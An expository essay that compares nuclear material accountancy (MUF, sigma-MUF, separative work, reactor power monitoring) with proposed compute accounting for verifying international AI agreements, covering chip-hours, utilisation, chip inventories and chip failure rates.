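# Compute accounting without a conservation law: what could replace "material unaccounted for"

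## Nuclear material balances and the units of compute

Nuclear material accountancy means keeping records of uranium, plutonium and thorium and checking them against measurements of the material. Plant operators keep the records, national authorities report them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, verifies them independently. The aim is to detect if a state takes material from a declared civil plant to make a weapon. The difference between the recorded and measured amounts is called "material unaccounted for" (MUF), and inspectors have decades of experience in deciding how large a difference is worth worrying about.

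Some researchers would like a comparable check on computing power. Training and running the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips for months at a time. If states ever agree on rules for that work, each will want to know that the others are not doing more of it than they declare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls one part of such a check "compute accounting". One weakness of the analogy is that missing plutonium still exists and can be found later, while an idle hour on a chip cannot be recovered. It is hard to judge how much of the nuclear method still applies without the definitions used in both fields.

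### The balance equation

Each MUF figure covers one material balance area over one material balance period. The area is a plant, or part of one, with boundaries drawn so that the operator can measure everything that crosses them and, when necessary, everything inside. The period runs from one physical inventory to the next. In a physical inventory, typically taken once a year, the operator establishes what material is actually there. The closing inventory of one period is the opening inventory of the next.

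The equation, in the form on the US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* page, is

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

- PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period.
- X is the sum of all increases: mostly receipts from other plants, but also, for example, plutonium that a reactor creates.
- Y is the sum of all decreases: shipments, waste that the operator measures and discards, and losses to radioactive decay or burn-up.
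- PE is the physical inventory at the end.

The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be present if every entry is right. If a plant opens the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 790 kg, its book inventory is 510 kg. If the operator measures 507 kg at the end of the year, MUF is 3 kg. A positive figure is an apparent loss. If the operator had measured 512 kg, MUF would have been −2 kg, an apparent gain. Apparent gains happen regularly, and nobody treats them as real.

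*Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards* (Pillay, 1989), a Los Alamos training manual, presents the equation as conservation of mass with estimates in place of true values. If the true values were known and no material were lost, the two sides would be equal. In practice they hardly ever are, for different reasons in two kinds of plant.

### Items and bulk material

At some sites, including most reactors and stores for reactor fuel, the material stays inside discrete, identifiable objects. Reactor fuel, for example, arrives and leaves as assemblies. Inspectors at these sites use item accountancy, which means they count the objects, check their identities and confirm that nobody has opened or swapped them. Because the objects can be counted exactly, MUF should be zero. Any other value points to a problem that someone has to investigate, though it may be only a clerical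 mistake.

Statistics still come in, because inspectors seldom check every object. The IAEA (2022) gives, in its *Safeguards Glossary*, a formula for the number of items n to check out of N:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

Here β is the highest chance of missing a diversion that the inspectors will accept, and D is the number of items a thief would have to empty to collect the amount that matters. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each, and the inspectors want a 90% chance of catching the removal of 8 kg. Then β is 0.1, D is 8, and the inspectors need to check 51 cans. This assumes that an emptied can is easy to recognise. A thief could also collect 8 kg by taking 40 g from every can, and detecting that requires precise measurement of the contents.

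Bulk accountancy depends on precise measurement. Plants that convert, enrich or reprocess nuclear material, or make fuel from it, handle powders, solutions and gases. There are no objects to count, so operators weigh, sample and assay, and each step adds some error. Material also sticks to the equipment. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) describes a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai-mura in Japan where powder settled in the glove boxes from soon after start-up in 1988. By 1994 the plant's MUF had grown to about 69 kg. Because the instrument for measuring the residue in place had an uncertainty of about 15%, the IAEA could not rule out, at 95% confidence, that a bomb's worth was missing, even if all 69 kg was dust in the glove boxes. The operator eventually removed and cleaned the old glove boxes and replaced them, at a total cost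 of $100 million, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg.

A non-zero MUF is normal at a bulk plant, so inspectors need to know how large a MUF could arise from measurement error alone.

### Measurement error and sigma-MUF

An operator calculates the amount of plutonium in a tank of solution by multiplying a measured volume by a measured concentration. Both measurements have random and systematic errors, which Burr and Hamada, in *Bayesian Updating of Material Balances Covariance Matrices Using Training Data*, distinguish by how many measurements each error affects. A random error affects a single measurement. Random errors vary high and low, so averaging repeated measurements reduces them. A systematic error affects many measurements in the same way. A scale that reads 0.2% high will do so for every drum until someone recalibrates it, and weighing the same drum ten times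 does not reduce the error.

Sigma-MUF (σ) is the standard deviation of MUF that these errors would produce if no material were missing. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* derives it from a simple model in which each measured amount equals the true amount multiplied by (1 + R + S), with R the random and S the systematic error. Write δR and δS for their relative standard deviations. If these are the same for every measurement, and the operator measures each of the four terms once, the result reduces to

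σ² ≈ (PB² + X² + Y² + PE²)(δR² + δS²) − 2·PB·PE·δS²

The subtraction at the end is needed because the same instruments measure the opening and closing stock. Their systematic error enters the balance twice with opposite signs, so much of it cancels.

For the plant with 3 kg missing, suppose both errors are 0.5%, as in Sandia National Laboratories' software tutorial *Exercise 4*. Sigma-MUF is then 8.7 kg, so the 3 kg gap is about a third of one standard deviation, too small to raise concern. This error level is plausible. It equals 1.1% of the year's receipts, and the IAEA's expected uncertainty for closing a balance is 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant and 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant. A real plant makes many separate measurements, which reduces the random part of the error but has less effect on the systematic part.

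The decision to raise an alarm then depends on how large MUF is relative to sigma-MUF. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, puts the usual threshold at two to three standard deviations. It treats the errors as normally distributed because a balance combines many measurements. If no material has been lost, about 95% of MUF values fall within two standard deviations of zero and 99.7% within three.

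Raising the threshold from two to three reduces false alarms, in which the operator has to explain a loss that never happened, but it also lets more real losses go undetected. There is no single agreed setting. The IAEA gives 1% as an example of a false-alarm probability, while Sandia National Laboratories describes 5% a year as common.

### How small a loss shows up

The official threshold for a loss that matters is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. These figures allow for the material a bomb-maker would lose in processing, so they are not critical masses.

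Suppose inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg, and will put up with a 5% chance of a false alarm. They are looking only for losses, so only the upper end of the bell curve counts, and 5% of it lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. That fixes the alarm threshold at 1.645σ. If someone has in fact removed an amount L, MUF scatters around L instead of around zero. For 95% of that scatter to land above the threshold, L has to sit another 1.645σ higher up. Therefore

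L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

and with L at 8 kg, sigma-MUF can be no more than 8 ÷ 3.29, or about 2.4 kg. The alarm would go off at 4 kg, halfway between no loss and the loss of interest.

The example plant falls far short of this. Its sigma-MUF of 8.7 kg puts the alarm threshold at 14.3 kg, so a theft of 8 kg would trigger the alarm less than one time in four. The plant could detect a loss with 95% probability only if the loss were at least about 29 kg, more than three significant quantities. To reduce sigma-MUF to 2.4 kg, the operator would have to cut every measurement error from 0.5% to roughly 0.14%. Larger plants would find this harder, because measurement errors grow with the amount of material while the significant quantity remains 8 kg.

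According to Lyman, the IAEA once used the factor of 3.29 to calculate the smallest loss it could expect to detect at a given plant, and adopted that as a relaxed goal where the 8 kg goal was unachievable. The Agency has apparently since dropped the practice. Some people see this as a tightening of standards, but Lyman suspects that it also hid an embarrassing number. He also thinks inspectors should accept more false alarms to make detection more likely. That is a judgement about how much harm a false alarm does, which can't be settled by arithmetic.

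### Seals, cameras and false books

So far this section has assumed that the operator's records are honest, but international inspectors cannot assume that. The IAEA distinguishes two ways of hiding a theft. In "diversion into MUF", the thief removes material, lets the records show the loss, and hopes that the shortfall will pass for measurement error. In "diversion into D", the thief removes material but leaves the records unchanged, so a container is still listed with its full contents. This kind of theft does not show up in MUF. Inspectors can find it only by measuring the container and comparing their figure with the operator's; the difference is the "D". They therefore re-measure a random sample of what operators declare, as well as checking that the totals add up.

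Inspectors cannot be on site all the time, so they rely on containment and surveillance between visits. Containment is a physical barrier, such as a vault wall or a welded cask, usually with a seal that nobody can open without leaving a trace. Surveillance is mostly cameras, along with radiation monitors that detect fuel passing through a gate. Both preserve "continuity of knowledge", the assurance that a container measured last year still holds what it held then, but neither measures how much material is present. This assurance saves a lot of re-measuring. For instance, a reactor core can stay under seal from one refuelling to the next, and inspectors verify its contents when it is next open. Cameras also help confirm that no material has bypassed the points where the operator measures the flow, without which the X and Y in the equation would mean little.

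The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) treats accountancy as the fundamental safeguards measure and containment and surveillance as complements to it. A broken seal or a gap in the video does not prove that anything is missing, so inspectors remeasure the material to find out.

### FLOP, chip-hours and utilisation

Computing has its own units, and they are easy to confuse because one counts work and another counts the speed of work.

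A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A job's FLOP count is the total number of these steps, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. A chip's peak rating is the FLOP/s it would reach if all its arithmetic circuits were always busy. The rating depends on the number format, because a chip can generally process lower-precision numbers faster. Manufacturers publish these ratings, but Baker and colleagues note that a manufacturer might collude with the party under inspection, especially if both are in the same country. They suggest comparing a chip with known reference chips or, for more precision, stripping it down layer by layer and scanning it.

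A chip-hour is one AI chip available for one hour, whether or not it does anything useful. The unit is familiar because cloud companies bill in it, and much easier to measure than operations.

Utilisation, the share of its peak that a chip delivers, connects chip-hours to FLOP. It has two versions because chips sometimes repeat calculations. In training, a chip runs a forward pass through the model's calculations and then a backward pass that works out how to adjust the model. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and engineers often have the chip recalculate them because fetching them from memory can be slower. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts only the operations that the model requires, while hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) also counts the repeats.

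A chip with a peak rating of 10^15 FLOP/s can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. Suppose that in one hour of training it performs 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, of which 1.44 × 10^18 are operations the model requires and 0.36 × 10^18 are repeats.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time used | 1 chip × 1 hour | 1 chip-hour |
| HFU | 1.8 ÷ 3.6 | 50% |
| MFU | 1.44 ÷ 3.6 | 40% |

When a model is answering queries, there is normally no backward pass and nothing to recompute, so the two figures are the same. Training can commonly reach an MFU of around 50%. Across all kinds of work, Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1% to about 90%, so chip-hours alone are a poor guide to how much arithmetic was done.

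### Two meanings of "compute accounting"

The phrase "compute accounting" had a narrower meaning before 2025. Baker and colleagues quote a definition that Heim and colleagues published the year before, which covers the measurements and techniques that yield "an estimation of the amount of compute consumed by a customer" on a particular cluster. A cloud company does something similar when it bills a customer. This produces a single estimate, with nothing to balance it against.

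Baker and colleagues' compute accounting compares the compute that an operator's chips supplied over some period with the uses the operator has declared, each of which the verifier (the party checking the declaration) has confirmed by separate means. Ideally, the declared uses add up to all of the compute supplied. If they cover a sufficiently high fraction of it, the operator cannot have done large-scale undeclared work on those chips. This conclusion applies only to known clusters, just as a MUF covers only one material balance area. Finding undeclared data centres is a separate task.

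The remainder in such a comparison can be called unaccounted compute. It is the estimated compute used minus the compute that verified declarations account for, in a stated unit. Suppose a site runs 1,000 of the chips from the example for 30 days, for a total of 720,000 chip-hours. If the declared jobs account for 684,000 chip-hours, unaccounted compute is 36,000 chip-hours, or 5% of the total. This is the amount 50 chips would supply in the same 30 days.

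This resembles a MUF, but it has no opening or closing stock, because chip-hours can't be stored. It also depends on an assumption about utilisation. A training job is declared as a number of operations, and converting that to chip-hours means dividing by the chip's peak rating and by an MFU. The figure of 684,000 assumes a job of 9.85 × 10^23 FLOP at an MFU of 40%. If the operator's engineers achieved only 38%, the same job used all 720,000 chip-hours and no chips were missing.

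## What conservation contributes, and how safeguards handle rates

In the 1,000-chip example, changing the assumed utilisation by two percentage points eliminated the gap. Plutonium balances have large errors too, but nobody can remove them by choosing a different conversion factor, because matter is conserved. Conservation helps inspectors in several ways. Computing has no equivalent for some of these and partial substitutes for others.

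### What inspectors gain from conservation

Because material is conserved, inspectors know before seeing any results from a plant that MUF should scatter around zero if nobody has removed anything and the instruments have no bias. Real plants deviate from this ideal, but the dust that raised MUF at Tokai-mura was still in the building, where the operator could find it.

Unaccounted compute has no natural value of this kind. Honest data centres lose time to idle chips, repairs and crashed jobs, and a verifier has to estimate how much is normal. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a high utilisation, so that an operator can't gain hidden compute by running more efficiently than the verifier expects. But this can cause false alarms about honest operators. At an assumed MFU of 50%, the 1,000-chip site's declared job accounts for only about 547,000 chip-hours, and 173,000 seem to be missing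 instead of 36,000. To limit false alarms, Baker and colleagues propose estimating the best MFU that engineers can achieve in practice and helping operators reach it.

A conserved quantity also links measurements that different people make with different instruments. One plant weighs a drum of uranium oxide and ships it, and the next plant weighs it on arrival. In an example from the IAEA, the shipper states 100 kg and the receiver measures 95 kg. This 5 kg "shipper/receiver difference" needs an explanation, whichever figure is wrong. Compute verifiers can also take separate measurements, such as chip-hours from a power meter and operations from an analysis of the declared code. But these measure different things, and comparing them requires a utilisation figure that depends on the skill of the operator's engineers. The closest equivalent to a shipper and receiver is a cloud company and its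 customer, who both have a record of the chip-hours rented, but the customer's figure usually comes from the company's meter.

Inspectors can also measure a doubtful stock again. Baker and colleagues note that this is slow and expensive, but the material is still in its tanks and cans. Inspectors cannot re-measure last month's chip-hours. They can recount the chips and rerun a declared job to check the declared result, but neither step shows that the chips did nothing else last month.

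Finally, plutonium that is missing from a plant must be somewhere else. A thief has to store and process it before it becomes a weapon, and each step gives inspectors another chance to find it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and give off radiation. A missing chip-hour no longer exists. Its result may exist, for instance as a trained model, but a model is much easier to hide than plutonium. One with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB, which fits on a memory stick, and copying it leaves the original where it was.

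### Laws and identities

A balance can close without relying on a law of nature. An available chip is either busy or idle, so available chip-hours always equal busy chip-hours plus idle ones. This accounting identity holds by definition. Conservation of mass, by contrast, is a claim that experiments could have refuted, and it relates quantities that people can measure separately.

The distinction matters when an operator lies. Suppose the operator of the 1,000-chip site reports 684,000 busy chip-hours, and the verifier subtracts them from the available 720,000 to get 36,000 idle ones. The two figures would add up to 720,000 even if the chips had really been busy for 710,000 chip-hours, because the verifier calculated the idle time from the operator's report. The identity tests the report only if the verifier measures idle time separately, for instance from the power that each server draws.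 If those measurements show 10,000 idle chip-hours, the reported busy time and measured idle time fall 26,000 chip-hours short of the total, and the operator has to explain the gap.

Company accounts work the same way. Owners' equity is defined as assets minus debts, so a firm's balance sheet balances even if a cashier is stealing, which is why auditors count the cash. The IAEA's accounting handbook compares nuclear accountancy to financial accounting but warns of "vast differences". The most relevant difference here is that nuclear accountants have a physical reason to expect a particular answer.

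Even so, they need separate measurements as much as auditors do. MUF is also a remainder, and an operator can manipulate it through any entry that nobody checks. The IAEA calls such entries "MUF tuners". They include discarded material, transfers to waste and losses through nuclear reactions. An operator who removes 8 kg of plutonium and records an extra 8 kg of plutonium in waste will have a MUF of zero. The law of conservation helps detect this only once someone has measured the plutonium in the waste drums.

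The total in the chip-hour identity is fairly secure, since a chip can't supply more than 24 chip-hours in a day. The weak point is how that total is divided between declared and undeclared work, which no law of nature constrains. Energy is conserved, so electricity offers a physical balance, but someone still has to convert joules into operations.

### What a finished computation leaves behind

Computing does leave some residue. A data centre that trained a model last year gave off heat, aged its chips, wrote logs to its disks and probably kept the model. Each of these is evidence of the computation, but none is as good as a stock of material.

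Almost all the electricity that a chip draws turns into heat, which the cooling system carries out of the building. While the chips are running, this heat provides a check on the power meters. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the measured power with the cooling equipment and the heat emissions, in case the operator has hidden cables or unmetered generators. Heat can also be detected from a distance. In *Colloquium*, a review of neutrino detectors for nuclear security, Bernstein, Bowden and colleagues (2020) describe how satellite and aerial images of a reactor's warm water or air can show whether it is on, and can be correlated with its power. But heat disperses, so an inspector who visits a data centre in March can't measure the heat it gave off in January. Heat also isn't a measure of the number of operations, because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data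 and the clock speed.

Wear is longer-lasting evidence of use. Voltage and heat slowly degrade transistors, and repeated warming and cooling strains the solder joints. An examiner could perhaps tell a chip that had run hot for three years from one that had stayed in its box, which would help if the operator claimed that the chip was an unused spare. But declared and undeclared work age a chip in the same way. To estimate total running time, the examiner would need reference chips of the same model with known histories, and would have to allow for differences in temperature and manufacture. An undeclared 5% of a year's use would very probably be smaller than the error in that estimate.

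Data centres also routinely produce logs. Scheduling software records when jobs start and finish, servers record temperatures and faults, and billing systems record what customers used. Nuclear plants keep similar operating records, and IAEA inspectors check whether they agree with the accounting records. An operator who falsifies one log has to make the others match, and may overlook one. But the operator controls all of them and can rewrite a digital file without leaving a physical trace, so ordinary logs are more likely to expose a careless operator than a state that has prepared its deception. Records made for verification and protected against later changes could be more reliable.

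Trained weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, are the nearest thing to a product that inspectors could examine. A very capable model is evidence that someone used a lot of computing to train it, and an expert who knew the best training methods could estimate roughly how much. File size doesn't help with this estimate, because a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB whether its developer trained it on one trillion words or ten trillion, although the longer run needs about ten times as many operations. Performance is a better guide but still a poor one, because training methods improve and a developer can avoid most of the computation by starting from an existing model or by training on a stronger model's answers. Weights also contain no reliable sign of where the training took place or of other runs that the developer abandoned. Answering queries doesn't change the weights,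 so inspectors can't use them to tell how many queries a model has handled.

### Nuclear material that appears and disappears

Nuclear material is also less permanent than its contrast with fleeting computation suggests. Plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years, so a store that holds 100 kg of it loses nearly 5 kg in a year even if no one removes any. Reactors split uranium and create plutonium. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that a typical large power reactor produces 100–200 kg of plutonium a year, which is 12 to 25 significant quantities.

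Operators calculate these changes and enter them under X as "nuclear production" and under Y as "nuclear loss", in the IAEA's terms. For a reactor, the calculation uses the total heat produced over the period, taken from the operating records. Nobody weighs the new plutonium, because it is inside highly radioactive fuel. According to Bernstein and colleagues, instruments outside the fuel can't measure its uranium or plutonium directly, because radiation from fission products masks their signals. The most common check on spent fuel uses a viewing device that picks up the blue glow around it in the storage pool. This confirms little more than that the fuel is there and is radioactive enough to produce that glow.

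A wrong figure can therefore stay in the books for decades. Bernstein and colleagues warn that a reactor operator could produce extra plutonium by misdeclaring the fuel's composition or its burn-up (the energy the reactor has extracted from it). The error may be discovered if the fuel goes to a reprocessing plant, whose operator dissolves it and measures the plutonium in the solution. It then appears as a shipper/receiver difference.

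Nuclear accountancy can therefore handle a quantity that grows and shrinks, as long as someone can calculate the changes from things inspectors can check. For reactor fuel, one of those things is the reactor's thermal power, a rate that is added up over time.

### Separative work at enrichment plants

Enrichment plants also have a rate that inspectors can compare with declared use. Natural uranium contains about 0.71% uranium-235. An enrichment plant splits it into a product that contains more and a remainder, called tails, that contains less. Both the uranium as a whole and the uranium-235 are conserved:

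F = P + T

F·x_F = P·x_P + T·x_T

F, P and T are the amounts of feed, product and tails, and each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that material. These equations do not show how much effort the separation took. The industry measures that effort as separative work, W:

W = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F)

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

V, the value function, is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. Separating a mixture therefore raises the total value, and W is the size of the increase. Because V has no units, W is expressed in kilograms or tonnes, but it measures an amount of service, much like a chip-hour, rather than the weight of any material. If a centrifuge stands idle for a day, the separative work it could have done that day cannot be recovered.

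Suppose inspectors establish that a plant made 10 t of 3% enriched uranium in a year:

| Material | Amount (t) | Uranium-235 | V(x) | Amount × V(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 10.00 | 3.00% | 3.268 | 32.7 |
| Tails | 55.85 | 0.30% | 5.771 | 322.3 |
| Feed | 65.85 | 0.71% | 4.870 | 320.7 |

Adding the first two results and subtracting the third gives 34.3 t of separative work, or 3.43 t for each tonne of product. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (Yılmaz, Hou and Hero, 2016) takes the same figure from an IAEA fuel-cycle simulator.

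Inspectors can compare this with the plant's installed capacity, which is the number of centrifuges multiplied by the work each can do in a day. If the plant can do 0.1 t a day, it can do 36.5 t in a year. The measured material accounts for 34.3 t, leaving 2.2 t, or 6%, unexplained. Some machines may have been under repair or performing below their rating, or the operator may have been enriching uranium in secret.

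The 2.2 t is less than half of the about 5.4 t of separative work needed to make a significant quantity of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium. Starting from the plant's own 3% product would take only about 1.7 t, because most of the work has already been done. But that would use up roughly 1.1 t of product, a loss that would be obvious in the material balance. The capacity check and the material balance can therefore each detect misuse that the other might miss.

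The result is sensitive to the tails. If the plant had stripped them to 0.27%, the same product would have needed only 62.0 t of feed but 36.5 t of work, the plant's entire capacity. An operator who wanted to hide spare capacity could therefore declare tails of 0.27% when they were really 0.30%. The tails are stored in cylinders, so inspectors can catch this by weighing and sampling the contents months later.

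Yılmaz and colleagues tried to detect secret enrichment without access to the material. They simulated a plant that ships a tonne at a time, at one of three enrichments and one of two speeds. An observer sees only the time between shipments and the average power consumption, which serves as a proxy for the rate of separative work. In the test data, the plant also made 1 kg of 90% enriched uranium alongside about one shipment in five, adding 0.19 t of separative work each time. It ran slightly harder during those shipments to avoid a conspicuous delay. Three standard tests that treated time and power separately performed poorly. Only their own test, which also multiplied time by power to get the total work, raised the alarm within a reasonable time.

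That result is encouraging for monitoring a rate, but the simulated conditions were favorable. The work needed for a given product varied by only 0.03 t, so each diversion stood out by more than six standard deviations once the observer knew what the plant was making. An observer would have to estimate separative work from electricity use with an error of less than 1% to match this in practice.

### Thermal power at research reactors

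An operator can misuse a research reactor without touching the declared fuel. The operator places undeclared natural uranium in or near the core, where neutrons turn some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, and later takes the uranium out. Every declared fuel element is still in place, so MUF is zero.

Inspectors can measure a reactor's heat to estimate the most plutonium it could have made. Each fission releases about 200 million electronvolts of energy and two or three neutrons. One neutron has to cause the next fission, and the coolant and structure absorb some of the others. If exactly one neutron per fission were left over to make plutonium, each megawatt-day of heat would yield about 1.07 g. Research reactors generally make less. Bernstein and colleagues describe a 40-megawatt reactor, fuelled with natural uranium and moderated by heavy water, that makes about 10 kg of plutonium in a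 year at full power. It produces 14,600 megawatt-days of heat in that year, so the yield is just under 0.7 g per megawatt-day.

*Safeguards at research reactors*, a 1996 IAEA article by Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm, reports studies showing that a research reactor below about 25 megawatts can't make 8 kg of plutonium in a year. The arithmetic supports this, since a 25-megawatt reactor would have to yield 0.88 g per megawatt-day to make 8 kg in a year, well above the yield of the heavy-water reactor. The IAEA therefore applied extra checks only to reactors above 25 megawatts, which were then about 10 of the roughly 180 research reactors and similar assemblies under safeguards.

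One way to measure the heat is with a thermohydraulic power monitor, which records how fast coolant flows through the reactor and how much warmer it gets:

thermal power = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

If 400 kg of water passes through every second and warms by 15°C, the power is 400 × 4.18 × 15, or about 25,000 kilowatts (25 megawatts). Adding up the readings over time gives the total energy, which can be compared with the operator's declaration. Suppose the operator declares 200 days at 25 megawatts, which is 5,000 megawatt-days, and the monitor records 6,200. At the heavy-water reactor's yield, the extra 1,200 megawatt-days could have made about 0.8 kg of plutonium.

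A power reading on its own only sets a limit on a reactor's plutonium production, although the IAEA describes the monitor as a way to calculate it. Even if the reactor had run exactly as declared, its 5,000 megawatt-days could have made about 3.4 kg of plutonium at the same yield. Power monitoring can rule out the production of 8 kg if it shows that the reactor was shut down or ran too briefly to make that much. Otherwise, according to Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm, inspectors can use cameras and seals to confirm that nobody put uranium targets in or took them out, or they can check whether the consumption of fresh fuel and the burn-up of spent fuel fit the declared operations.

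In practice there are wide gaps. Bernstein and colleagues say that inspectors monitor power in real time at only a few research reactors. The US government laboratory PNNL reports that the IAEA inspects some of the smaller ones less than once a year, and that past misuse often came to light long afterwards. Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm acknowledge that small-scale plutonium production, such as 2 kg a year, is harder to rule out, though an operator could reach 8 kg that way in four years. The IAEA was then introducing swipe samples, which can pick up tiny traces left by extracting plutonium from irradiated uranium. These can reveal that production took place, but not how much.

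A power reading also doesn't show what is in the core. Reactors emit antineutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything, at a rate that depends on both power and fuel. Over an 18-month fuel cycle at constant power, the rate falls by about 10% as the reactor uses up uranium and builds up plutonium. Bulaevskaya and Bernstein (2010), in *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution*, simulated a test based on this decline. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a 95% chance of detecting within 90 days that someone had replaced 73 kg of plutonium with uranium. But that much plutonium is nine significant quantities, and because the rate also depends on power, inspectors would need a trustworthy power reading to interpret it. Akindele, Bowden and colleagues (2021) interviewed 41 experts for *Nu Tools* and found that safeguards specialists were satisfied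 with their existing tools at the vast majority of reactors and saw no specific role there for antineutrino detectors.

### Capacity multiplied by time

The same calculation works for chips. Inspectors multiply capacity by the time it was available and compare the result with the declared use.

| | Enrichment plant | Research reactor | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Separative work per day | Thermal power | Number of chips |
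| Total over time | Tonnes of separative work | Megawatt-days | Chip-hours |
| Declared use | Product and tails | Operating schedule and fuel burn-up | Training runs and queries |
| Physical evidence afterwards | Product and tails | Spent fuel and irradiated targets | Chip wear |

In all three cases an unused day is lost, and honest operators rarely use everything they have. The enrichment plant's expected gap is not zero either. Inspectors have to know enough about centrifuges to judge whether 6% is normal downtime, just as a verifier would have to know enough about chips. This is a closer precedent for a chip-hour balance than MUF is.

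The parallel fails once the work is over, because nuclear work leaves physical evidence. If inspectors doubt the enrichment plant's figures, they can sample the tails and recalculate the work. Spent fuel also contains evidence of its history, because fission products build up in it as the reactor runs. Bernstein and colleagues consider a case in which inspectors lose access to the 40-megawatt reactor for a month, when its core holds 8 kg of plutonium. Once the reactor is running again, a five-tonne antineutrino detector 20 m away could establish within seven days, with 90% confidence, whether someone had swapped the core. Within 90 days it could measure the plutonium in the core to an accuracy of 1.2 kg.

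Chips retain no comparable record. After a month without access, a verifier might find all 1,000 chips in place and running the declared job, but still not know what they had computed during that month. Trained weights would not supply the missing record, because they resemble an enriched product without its tails. An inspector with only the 10 t of product could not tell whether it had taken 34.3 t of work or 36.5 t, and AI developers differ far more than that in how efficiently they train. A verifier therefore has to measure computing while it happens or arrange in advance for evidence that will last.

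## Counting chips

Most computing leaves little behind, but the chips that do it last for years, so inspectors can count and recount them. Each chip has its own serial number, and nobody can dilute a chip or divide it between two buildings. Chips therefore suit item accountancy, the method inspectors use for reactor fuel assemblies, and they give compute accounting a physical opening and closing stock to balance.

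### The chip balance

The balance area could be a data centre, a company or a country. In each case,

closing count = opening count + deliveries − transfers − returns − chips destroyed

Suppose a company starts the year with 100,000 AI chips:

| Entry | Chips | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opening count | 100,000 | Last year's inventory |
| New deliveries | +12,000 | Seller's and carrier's records, serial numbers checked on arrival |
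| Warranty replacements received | +450 | Manufacturer's record pairing old and new serial numbers |
| Sales to other operators | −6,000 | Buyers' entries for the same serial numbers |
| Failed chips returned | −450 | Manufacturer's receipt and test results |
| Retired chips destroyed | −2,000 | Inspector's record of the destruction |
| Book count | 104,000 | |

If inspectors find 103,985 chips, the count is 15 short. The expected discrepancy is zero, as it is for fuel assemblies, so even a gap of 0.014% needs an explanation. The books list each chip's serial number, so the company has to account for 15 particular chips. They may be in a repair shop, or a clerk may have entered a shipment late.

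Comparing lists of serial numbers is stricter than comparing totals. If the company had secretly sold 500 chips and filled the racks with 500 unregistered ones, comparing serial numbers would reveal the swap even though the total was unchanged. The parties also have to agree on what counts as one chip, since some current AI chips combine two large pieces of silicon in a single package.

Each delivery or sale involves two parties, so inspectors can compare two sets of records. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose tracing a random sample of chips through export licences, carriers' tracking data and warehouse records. They expect this to work only against cheats of low to moderate sophistication. People can forge documents, and many small resellers stand between the manufacturer and the final owner.

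Destruction is harder to confirm afterwards, because inspectors can't recount melted chips. Baker suggests inspecting the destruction itself, or making owners store old chips until they are obsolete. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adds that if an owner reports that a large number of chips were destroyed beyond recognition, the report should lead to an investigation.

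### Failed chips and replacements

An operator could also hide working chips by reporting them as broken. To judge whether such reports are plausible, a verifier needs to know how often AI chips fail.

The most direct evidence comes from *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), which studied two groups of Nvidia chips at an academic computing centre in Illinois. Technicians replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days and two of 608 newer H100s in 146 days. The annual replacement rates were 0.36% for the A100s, 0.82% for the H100s and 0.45% for the two groups together. Avellar and Grunewald use the combined figure, which would mean about 450 replacements a year in a fleet of 100,000.

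With only six replacements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1% a year. The chips were also busy only about half the time, so the rate could be higher in a cluster that trains models around the clock.

Some failure figures are much higher, but they count different events. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that failures interrupt training on a 100,000-chip cluster at Meta about every 18 minutes, or some 29,000 times a year. In a smaller job at Meta, the causes of interruptions included software bugs, network cables and maintenance, and seven faulty servers accounted for 37 interruptions. The Illinois centre had more than 16,000 critical errors in the period when it made the six replacements.

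Restarting on the same hardware often fixes a failure. *Leto* (2026) cites figures of 22.7% of failures fixed this way across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a separate study of 256 chips. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. A verifier who mistook this monthly failure rate for a replacement rate would let an operator with 100,000 chips write off at least 24,000 a year.

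A server that is out of service does not necessarily contain a broken chip. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which covers a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s, reports that operators withdraw servers because of confirmed faults, poor performance or caution. The chips inside stay in the count until they leave the site.

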